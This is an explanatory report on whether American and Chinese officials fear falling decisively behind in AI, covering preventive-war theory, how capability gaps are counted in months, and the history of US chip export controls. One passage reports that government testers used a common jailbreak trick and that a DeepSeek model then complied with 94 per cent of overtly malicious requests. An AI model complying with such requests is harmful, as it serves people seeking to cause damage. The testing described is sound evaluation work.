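# How American and Chinese officials see their position in AI competition, and whether either fears imminent strategic disadvantage

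## Why beliefs about who is ahead affect the risk of conflict

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. If either government believed it was about to fall decisively behind, it could act rashly and raise the risk of war. Leaders who expect to lose ground slowly have time to invest, copy, recruit and bargain, but those who think a rival will be able to impose its will on them within months or a few years (an imminent strategic disadvantage) may conclude that they must act now. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, judged in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026) that neither side was thinking this way.

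The fear is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them in nearly all. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller lists what advocates think AGI could give the state that has it: weapons and cyberattacks that nobody else can defend against, a shield against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. Whether AGI would provide any of these is disputed. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about what AGI can do affect the risk of war more than what it can actually do.

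### Preventive action and the commitment problem

Preventive action means using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Pre-emption is a response to an attack that the rival has already set in motion or is about to launch. A state that pre-empts expects to be fighting within hours or days whatever it does, while a state that acts preventively could have peace for years but fights sooner because it expects to be in a weaker position later. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal and that preventive war usually is not. AI competition mostly raises the preventive problem, since training a model is not an attack and the worry is what its owner could do with it afterwards.

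Preventive war is puzzling because war harms both sides, so a rising state should be willing to make concessions to its rival to avoid an attack. The standard explanation, from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that the rising state cannot credibly promise to stay moderate. It can make concessions now, but once it is stronger, its leaders will find it worthwhile to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. Both sides can see this in advance. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

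In his model the rising state has a probability p₁ of winning a war now and a higher probability p₂ from the next period on. The declining state pays a cost c if it fights, and leaders weigh each period by a factor δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the one before it. The most generous thing the rising state can do is to give up everything in dispute today. From tomorrow it will demand as much as the declining state would just tolerate without fighting. Even after that one-period gift, the declining state does better by attacking at once whenever

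δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Roughly, a large enough expected loss of power outweighs the cost of war. If leaders care a lot about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so a fairly modest shift in power is enough. The two states in this model agree about who is stronger and by how much, so better intelligence would not remove the danger. The declining state's leaders may choose war even if they don't expect an invasion, because they fear the peace terms they would have to accept once the rival has grown stronger.

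Fearon uses July 1914 as an example. German leaders thought Russian power was growing dangerously, and that a stronger Russia would press harder against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. No one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint, and this was so obvious that there was no point in proposing one. Fearon does not claim that this reasoning caused the war by itself. The Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and fear of decline made them more willing to gamble. With AI, the more realistic worry may similarly be that leaders who think time is against them will take greater risks in some other crisis.

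In the model, a rising state can gain by limiting or giving away some of its new strength if that removes its rival's reason to attack. Mueller's options for averting attacks on AI projects include transparency and technology-sharing agreements, which would work in much the same way.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how leaders' beliefs can affect the choice between waiting and striking a rival's AI programme. Suppose a government values waiting at 60 if no shift of power comes and at 20 if one does. It values striking now at 50, after allowing for the drawbacks, including likely retaliation. If its leaders believe the chance of a shift is q, waiting is worth 60 − 40q on average. That is 56 at a 10 per cent chance, which makes waiting better, but only 44 at 40 per cent, which makes striking better. Striking becomes the better choice once the leaders believe the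 chance of a shift is above 25 per cent.

If the strike would merely delay the rival, and is worth only 35, the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent. Delay is probably the more likely result in AI, because a government that loses a data centre still has its researchers and can rebuild.

In this calculation, the decision depends on the cabinet's estimate of the chance of a shift, not the true chance. If a strike is worth 50, a cabinet that put the chance at 20 per cent would wait, while one that read the same intelligence file and put it at 30 per cent would strike.

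The incentive to strike falls on whichever side expects to decline, which may be the current leader if it fears that its rival will overtake it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. An American belief that China is catching up therefore needs as much attention as a Chinese belief that America is pulling away. The side that is behind may also have no wish to strike. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what they can through espionage, and then use the technology more effectively, a plan that a strike would ruin.

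The example's value of 20 for losing the AI race may be too low. Thirty years later, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argued that AGI would not let one nuclear power dominate another. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy all of its rival's weapons in a single attack or to block every weapon used in retaliation. The first requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. A rival can counter the second with decoys, unpredictable trajectories or bombs smuggled in ahead of time. North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. If Fearon is right, losing the AI race might leave a nuclear power with 40 in the example instead of 20. A strike worth 50 would then be the better choice only if the chance of a shift were above 50 per cent, and a strike worth 35 would never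 be.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the mechanisms of the 1995 article and finds a significant risk of war. The essay and Fearon's chapter disagree mainly about the size of the shift in power, and the chapter has the more detailed argument about that. His argument does not rule out every danger, however, and it can reassure only leaders who accept it. He allows that AGI could help a state to seize marginal territory, or help China to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also allows that the arms racing needed to keep nuclear deterrents secure would carry its own dangers.

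### What "ahead" can mean

The example treats a shift of power as one event, but American and Chinese officials can mean quite different things by the lead in AI. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, the editors cite an earlier article that counts five separate AI "races" between the two countries. The title of Jackson (2026), *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also refers to a sporting event with five disciplines.

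The most common way to judge which country is ahead is to compare their best models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and according to the research organisation Epoch AI, every one since 2023 has been American. A country can also be ahead in compute, the computing power that developers need to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Compute partly indicates who will be ahead later, because a country with more of it can train larger models next year and serve more users.

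Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy, a government or an army. A country that uses the second-best model in every factory may benefit more from AI than a country with the best model and few users. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, drew this conclusion from a robotics conference in Beijing and described the race as shifting from benchmark scores to robots and manufacturing.

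Influence abroad is another measure of who is ahead. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and Chinese developers have released many of the strongest. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. A country's influence can also grow quickly while its models trail in performance. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models, found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in both performance and adoption, but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI.

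Military use of AI is the hardest to observe and bears most directly on the risk of war. Fearon stresses that turning an idea into a working capability takes time, because it requires building factories, adapting production lines and training troops. He suspects that the largest military gain may go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient.

How each government measures its position affects the commitment problem. If Americans judge by the best model and the Chinese by diffusion, both may think they are winning, and neither has reason to fight to prevent its own decline. The risk of conflict is greater if each government worries most about the measure on which it is weakest, because both may then think they are losing.

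### How analysts count a gap in months

News reports usually give the capability gap between the two countries' best models in months. In outline, an analyst combines the results of many tests into one score, then counts how long after a model from one country reached a certain score a model from the other country matched it.

Small differences in scores on Epoch AI's index can change the estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, scored 141.00. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model on 28 May that scored 141.75, which implies a lag of just under four months. But OpenAI had released a slightly stronger model, o1, on 17 December 2024, which scored 142.67 in another edition of the index. The updated R1 fell a little short of that score. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it with 145.26 on 25 July 2025, more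 than seven months after o1's release. The scores of o1 and the updated R1 differ by less than their margins of error, so the difference that separates a four-month lag from a seven-month one may not be real. Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14.

The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's published results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, and some of them were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to them and for outsiders to check the result. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on one mathematics exam, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44 per cent on a private software test, against 78. *How Far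 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute which covers only hacking skills, put the same DeepSeek model four to seven months behind.

CAISI combines its test results using a technique from school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ (a different quantity from Fearon's δ), and the chance of success rises with θ − δ. Fitting this to thousands of right and wrong answers places every model on one scale, where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. The American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 12 times better. The data are sometimes limited. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had to estimate that Chinese model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of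 41 tasks.

Press accounts of the gap between American and Chinese AI differed widely in autumn 2026, partly because they measured it differently. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A percentage difference in test scores cannot be converted into months. On an easy test, where every good model scores above 90, a 3 per cent gap can hide a long lag.

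Measuring China's lag in months also obscures the gap in capability, which could widen while the lag stays the same if progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models in late 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A seven-month lag equals about eight points at the faster pace and three and a half at the slower one.

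The largest omission from public estimates of the gap is unreleased models. CAISI compares publicly available models, and Epoch AI counts from release dates, but a laboratory can keep its best model private for months while testing it or using it in its own research. Suppose the public gap is eight months and an American company has been holding back its newest model for six. The real gap is 14 months if Chinese laboratories release their models immediately, but still eight if they hold theirs back for just as long. Each government can find out more about its own laboratories than about the other's, so Washington and Beijing may be acting on different estimates of the gap, and both may differ from the public one.

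### A ladder of actions

Governments that fear falling behind have many options short of war. The table arranges them from the mildest to the gravest.

| Action | What it involves | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and technology denial | Export controls (limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools, models or know-how abroad); bans on access to models | Everyone, as a rule |
| Theft and espionage | Stealing model weights, chip designs or research; recruiting insiders | Few people, unless the victim goes public |
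| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training runs; damaging chips, cooling or power supplies | Often nobody for certain, since it can look like an accident |
| Strikes on data centres | Missiles, bombs or openly destructive cyberattacks | Everyone |
| Force elsewhere | Military moves made from fear of decline, for instance a blockade or invasion of Taiwan | Everyone, though the motive may stay unclear |

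Rival states routinely deny each other technology and spy on each other. Ahmed's account of China's difficulties in November 2026 concerns the mildest of these measures: export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Even these measures can worsen the commitment problem, because a country that loses access to chips has more reason to expect decline.

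Sabotage is the first step that counts as preventive action in the strict sense. It is also central to MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), a proposed deterrence regime in which states would disable any rival's bid for AI dominance. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI targets would cost the attacker very little, and that threats of retaliation are a weak deterrent when the victim cannot prove who attacked. Sabotage is therefore more tempting than its modest benefits would suggest.

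A strike on a data centre would leave less doubt about who was responsible, but its motive might have nothing to do with AGI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* treats such sites as targets for any adversary that wants to harm a rival. Motives would be even harder to judge in a conflict over Taiwan, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Fear of decline in AI could make a government more willing to fight over the island. Mueller notes that either side might also attack the other's AI industry in a war that began there for older reasons.

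### What counts as evidence of belief

Nobody outside the two governments can observe what their leaders believe, and the leaders have reasons to mislead. Fearon (1995) makes the general argument using a bargaining model in which one state can announce, without penalty, how willing it is to fight. In the equilibria he analyses, the other side makes the same demand as it would have without the announcement, and the risk of war stays the same, because a state would say whatever got it a better deal. Capabilities raise a similar problem. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians supposed, but Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

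Public statements about AI call for the same caution. American officials may call their country's lead fragile to get money for data centres, or commanding to take credit for existing policy. Chinese officials can play up their country's progress to show that export controls have failed, or play it down to avoid provoking new ones. A statement is better evidence of what the speaker believes when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when the speaker repeats it to audiences who want to hear different things.

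Anonymous briefings can reveal views that officials will not put their names to. They also let one faction present its own opinion as the government's, and readers cannot judge how close the source was to the decision. Several reports from separate sources are much stronger evidence than several that repeat the same source.

Expert writing can be dangerous if foreigners mistake it for policy. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at a Washington think tank, published a report on AGI and the superpowers. Wilkins (2026) covered it under the alarming headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, included Stokes's caveat that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. In China, 看看新闻全球眼's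 *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) presented the report as revealing American intentions and attributed the talk of attack to American anxiety. Yet even by that account, Stokes wanted defence and intelligence agencies to start working out what they would need to know to carry out a strike, which falls well short of proposing one. His report is good evidence that the idea was circulating in Washington but poor evidence of what the president believed, though it may have affected what people in Beijing thought the president believed. Chinese experts write within political limits, so their work shows at least what the authorities will tolerate, and sometimes more if the author advises the government.

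Conduct is the best evidence of what officials believe, because acting on a belief means giving something up. But the same action can have more than one explanation. A government may impose export controls because it is confident and wants to keep its lead, or because it is frightened. It may post guards around a data centre because it fears an attack, or only because it fears thieves. Actions are most informative when they would make no sense under the opposite belief. For example, it would be very strange for a government that expected to lose everything within a year to sell its rival large numbers of advanced chips. Some actions are also harder to detect than others. Governments publish export controls, while successful sabotage may look like an ordinary cooling failure. The absence of known sabotage is therefore much weaker evidence of restraint than the absence of missile strikes.

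## 2017 to early 2026: American officials and AI executives assume a lead

American officials have nearly always described the United States as ahead of China in AI, but they have been much less sure that it would stay ahead. Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that officials and AI leaders assumed both that the country was ahead and that it would remain so. He was right about the first assumption, but most officials thought the lead would last only if the government protected it, and they disagreed about how. Some officials under Joe Biden, president from 2021 to January 2025, also came to believe that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the others for good. They could stay fairly calm about this because they expected that country to be the United States.

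### Early warnings, 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing a race began with that plan, and companies quickly used those fears to their advantage. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators, who were questioning him after a privacy scandal, that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

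The most influential early warning came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell computing services to the government. In March 2021, the commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States within a decade if current trends continued, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

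The commissioners feared a slow decline from a position of strength, and they thought there was time to act. They recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, more public money for research and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics.

Some defence officials had a more immediate worry than who was ahead. In Brookings' 2025 essay collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that about five years earlier, serious defence officials in both Washington and Beijing were close to convinced that the other side was putting AI in control of its nuclear weapons, or was very near to doing so. They believed this even though it was widely understood that the AI of the time was brittle and that nobody could explain its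 decisions. Edelman compares the belief to a hallucination, in which each side imagined the worst of the technology in the hands of an adversary with the worst plausible instincts and was frightened enough to plan for it.

Experts kept discussing the subject in unofficial meetings while formal contacts were frozen, and quiet diplomacy followed. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, pledged that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Edelman's account is a recollection that names no officials, so it cannot show how widespread the suspicion was. But it describes how a crisis could develop even when a government is confident that its own AI is better, because it can still fear what a rival will do with worse AI. In Edelman's account, the fear came from misjudgement, and talking helped. Fearon's commitment problem is harder to resolve through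 talks, because it arises even when both sides judge the balance of power correctly.

### The chip controls of October 2022

After the commission closed, Schmidt founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to carry on its work. In *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), SCSP warned that the United States could lose the technology competition unless it took dramatic action. Four days later Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at the think tank's summit. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he gave up the aim the commission had recommended 18 months before. The government had previously used a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

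He told the audience that nothing about America's technological strength was inevitable, and that its competitor was willing to spend almost without limit to overtake it. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. Drawing on that example, he argued that export controls could penalize an adversary and wear down its forces over time, as well as keep technology out of its hands.

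On 7 October 2022 the US government stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a paper written soon afterwards at CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

Two later accounts explain the officials' thinking. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed Biden officials for a history of their China policy, and WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* draws on more than ten former officials and experts. Both attribute the policy largely to a small group who had worked at a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Two of them, Jason Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, went on to run technology policy at the White House. By the summer of 2021 their team had settled its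 approach in an internal paper, which a cabinet-level committee approved.

The team assumed that AI capabilities would keep growing with computing power, and that both would grow exponentially, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. In a hypothetical case where two countries start with equal computing power, and one quadruples it every year while the other triples it, the leader has a third more after one year, over four times as much after five, and nearly 18 times as much after ten. The team wanted to move fast because, by this reasoning, every year of delay made the controls less effective.

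A first plan was ready by late 2021, but the Treasury and the Commerce Department resisted it. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever America did. They preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would give Washington some leverage, rather than push them to build their own. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, broadly agreed, and near the end of Biden's term she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". But Biden sided with the security officials. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's angry response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 "enabled us to pull the trigger".

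In these arguments, Treasury officials thought the lead would shrink anyway, while National Security Council officials thought they could extend it. Neither group behaved as though defeat were months away, since they spent more than a year arguing over the details and then waited for a convenient moment.

Their motives also varied. Some told WIRED that they were explicitly thinking about AGI. Others were thinking about automated hacking, synthetic bioweapons, or a Chinese supercomputer that helped to develop hypersonic missiles. Some believed that a powerful AI system could help to build a better one, so the leading country would keep pulling ahead and its competitors would be stuck far behind. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials saw no guarantee that America would win and thought that losing would be disastrous. This is close to the reasoning behind preventive action, though the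 officials chose the mildest tool available.

People who describe their motives three years later may overstate their foresight. By 2025 AGI was a fashionable subject, and Chhabra was working for Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build it. Sullivan's September 2022 speech is better evidence of what officials were willing to say at the time. In it he presented AI as one of several important computing technologies, alongside biotechnology and clean energy, and did not mention AGI.

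### Short timelines and decisive advantage

Fear of AGI became much more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Transformer identifies three ideas that caught on in Washington: that AGI was close ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly ("fast takeoff"), and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance ("decisive strategic advantage"). *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, describes how officials' concern shifted from the misuse of advanced AI in general, in 2021 and 2022, to China in particular and what it might do if it reached AGI first.

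Sullivan still held a version of this view after leaving office. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he said that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender to China, and that chip controls should therefore be non-negotiable. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. That may well have been the mood, but a summary of unnamed sources cannot show how many officials expected AGI soon, or how soon.

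People outside the government made the same argument at greater length. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which democracies would advance quickly and deny their rivals chips. Authoritarian states could then liberalise in return for a share of the benefits, or face an alliance with stronger AI-equipped forces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an essay that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion dollars' worth of new computing and power plants. He then started a hedge fund that invests mostly in chips, data centres and energy companies. Philanthropic money also connected many of the people involved. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks, funded both RAND and the Georgetown think tank. The foundation, since renamed, is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article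 discloses.

The three ideas describe almost the worst case of the commitment problem, in which a very large shift of power is sudden and permanent. A government that believed in them and expected to come second would have a strong motive for sabotage or worse. Biden's officials drew a much milder conclusion because they expected to come first if they kept their nerve and held on to the chips. Sullivan later summed up the policy on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as competing "like hell" while managing the rivalry closely enough to avoid conflict. He thought that approach could last even after very powerful AI arrived.

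Officials kept tightening the controls. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) described chips as America's key advantage and reported that new restrictions were coming. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had made a chip for the Chinese market that went up to the limits of the 2022 rules. In October 2023 the Commerce Department rewrote those limits to cover a chip's total performance and its performance relative to size, and in December 2024 it tightened them again. Around then, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra called the American and allied position in chipmaking a significant advantage and said that how long it lasted would depend on controlling the technology until China could make its own.

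### DeepSeek R1 and the gap in months

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released the previous month. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) puts R1's training cost at about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, but adds that the full development cost was probably much higher. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800 chips, which were made for China to comply with the 2022 rules but then banned by the 2023 rules.

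A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars in market value in a day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but said cheaper methods were good news because American companies could use them too. David Sacks, a venture investor who had become Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump had scrapped the order before anyone in Washington had absorbed the news about R1, so Sacks was using evidence of a narrower lead to defend an earlier decision.

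In June, Sacks told a conference in Washington that China was perhaps three to six months behind in AI, not years. The White House then explained that he had meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Officials and executives often talked past each other because some meant models and others meant chips.

Leading executives offered their own estimates.

| Speaker | Date | View of China's position | What the speaker stood to gain |
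|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older | Tighter chip controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2025 | America was ahead, but by "not a huge amount of time" | Political support for new data centres and light regulation |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2025 | China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking | Permission to sell chips in China |
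| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | Chinese models might be only a matter of months behind, though Chinese companies had yet to show they could push the frontier forward | Less obvious, since he was not asking for a particular policy |

The executives' interests explain the policies they wanted better than they explain their estimates of the gap. Amodei and Hassabis both said Chinese models were months behind, which roughly matches Epoch AI's index, and Altman's vaguer remark is consistent with it. Huang's remark is the outlier, and he had the most direct financial interest. If China could already make comparable chips, export controls would do nothing but cost Nvidia sales. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who had worked on the controls under Biden, rejected Huang's claim and argued that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could not catch up.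 In November Huang went further and told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Within hours he issued a softer statement saying that China was nanoseconds behind and that America had to race ahead.

Companies also wrote to the government in March 2025, when it was preparing a national plan for AI. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic supported the aim of maintaining and strengthening American dominance, and Google wanted to ensure "that America's lead endures". All three described an existing lead that would be at risk without the policies they wanted. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, attached to requests ranging from faster data-centre construction to freer use of copyrighted material. A company making such requests gains most by presenting the lead as real but fragile, because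 a commanding lead would not need government help and a lost one might make investors question the value of their investment.

Government officials also assumed that the United States led. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes Trump's order to "sustain and enhance" American dominance and Vice President JD Vance's promise that American AI would continue to be the world's gold standard. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They did not predict that China would succeed.

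### The AI Action Plan and CAISI's test of DeepSeek

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Its first sentence declares that America is racing its rivals for "global dominance" in the technology. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, wider use of AI in government and the armed forces, and exports of complete American systems to friendly countries. Sacks had already defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. This goal is about market share, and a country can pursue it for decades without anybody reaching AGI.

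The plan did not estimate how far ahead America was or forecast an early end to the race. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

The plan also called for the government to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1 and the newer V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, including some private ones of its own. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers so that the results would reflect the models and not DeepSeek's app.

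The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. DeepSeek was known for being cheap, but one of the American models matched its best model's performance at a cost 35 per cent lower on average. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Yet downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

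CAISI's tests on hard tasks are a useful check on the claim that the gap had almost vanished. Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead on a popular ranking by users fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. But that test had become easy for good models by then, and CAISI's harder tasks again showed a gap between them.

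CAISI's evaluation was also limited because it covered only one Chinese company, leaving out Alibaba, whose models were also among China's strongest. It did not estimate the gap in months, unlike CAISI's 2026 test of DeepSeek V4. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. But CAISI also reported the surge in downloads, which did not fit a story of American dominance, and this makes its other findings more credible.

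### Selling chips from a position of confidence

The Trump government's decision to sell China advanced chips is the strongest evidence of what it believed. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. Huang lobbied Trump in person. According to Phenomenal World (2025), he argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if China had none. The government relented in July, and in August Trump agreed to license the sales in return for a share of the revenue. He called the H20 "obsolete". It was far from the best chip available, but it was very good at inference, which means running a trained model.

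Lutnick explained the reasoning on television in July, saying that America was not selling China its best chip, or its second or third best, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. About a week later the Action Plan called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security, which is compatible with Lutnick's position only if the H20 was too weak to matter.

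The next decision was harder to defend on those grounds. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. The H200 has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, and Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, described it as Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Trump withheld the newer Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin, and said the arrangement would preserve America's lead. This in effect revived the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned in 2022, under which China could buy one generation of chips but not the next.

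Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts". Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, had already called the sale of H20s a "unilateral surrender". But Buchanan did not think America was behind. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025) opens by saying that the American lead might seem unassailable, with American companies in front on almost every measure of general capability. Amodei said in January 2026 that America was many years ahead in making chips, and compared selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

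Both camps believed that America led in chips. Sacks and Huang thought this meant America could safely sell older chips, collect the money and keep Chinese developers using American hardware and software. Sullivan and Amodei thought the lead in chips produced the lead in everything else, so selling chips would give the advantage away. By Kahl's figures, American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent.

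The underlying disagreement was about when AGI would arrive and what it would do. If it was only a few years away and the first to reach it would gain lasting dominance, a year's worth of H200s might decide the outcome. If AI would spread gradually, like electricity, market share mattered more. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the first view. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had all but disproved it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* also argues for selling the chips if AGI is not imminent, and supports its case with the claim that AI progress had reached a plateau. Progress since then has been much too fast for that claim to stand, which weakens the case considerably, though a country might still have commercial reasons to sell.

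The H200 decision supports Mazarr's judgement, because a government that feared imminent strategic disadvantage would be very unlikely to make it, but there are other possible explanations. The Wire China describes export controls in Trump's second term as bargaining chips in trade negotiations, and Nvidia's lobbying clearly mattered. These pressures explain why Trump wanted to sell the chips, but he would probably have resisted them if he had thought the country's survival was at stake. It is harder to rule out that he didn't think much about AGI. If he was indifferent rather than confident, he would have made the same decision, but he could become alarmed more suddenly.

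### How long the lead could last

Outside the government, the main dissenters accepted that American models were the best but questioned how much this mattered. Kahl made the argument most fully in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs on 12 January 2026. He thought America still had a clear lead at the frontier, though a narrower one than before, and that the two countries' best models already differed only marginally on routine work such as summarising documents or writing simple code. He saw computing power as America's largest advantage, but thought China might gain ground in selling cheaper AI around the world and in building it into robots, factories and infrastructure. He thought each country would most likely lead in different parts of the field, and expected the sale of H200s to make this more likely.

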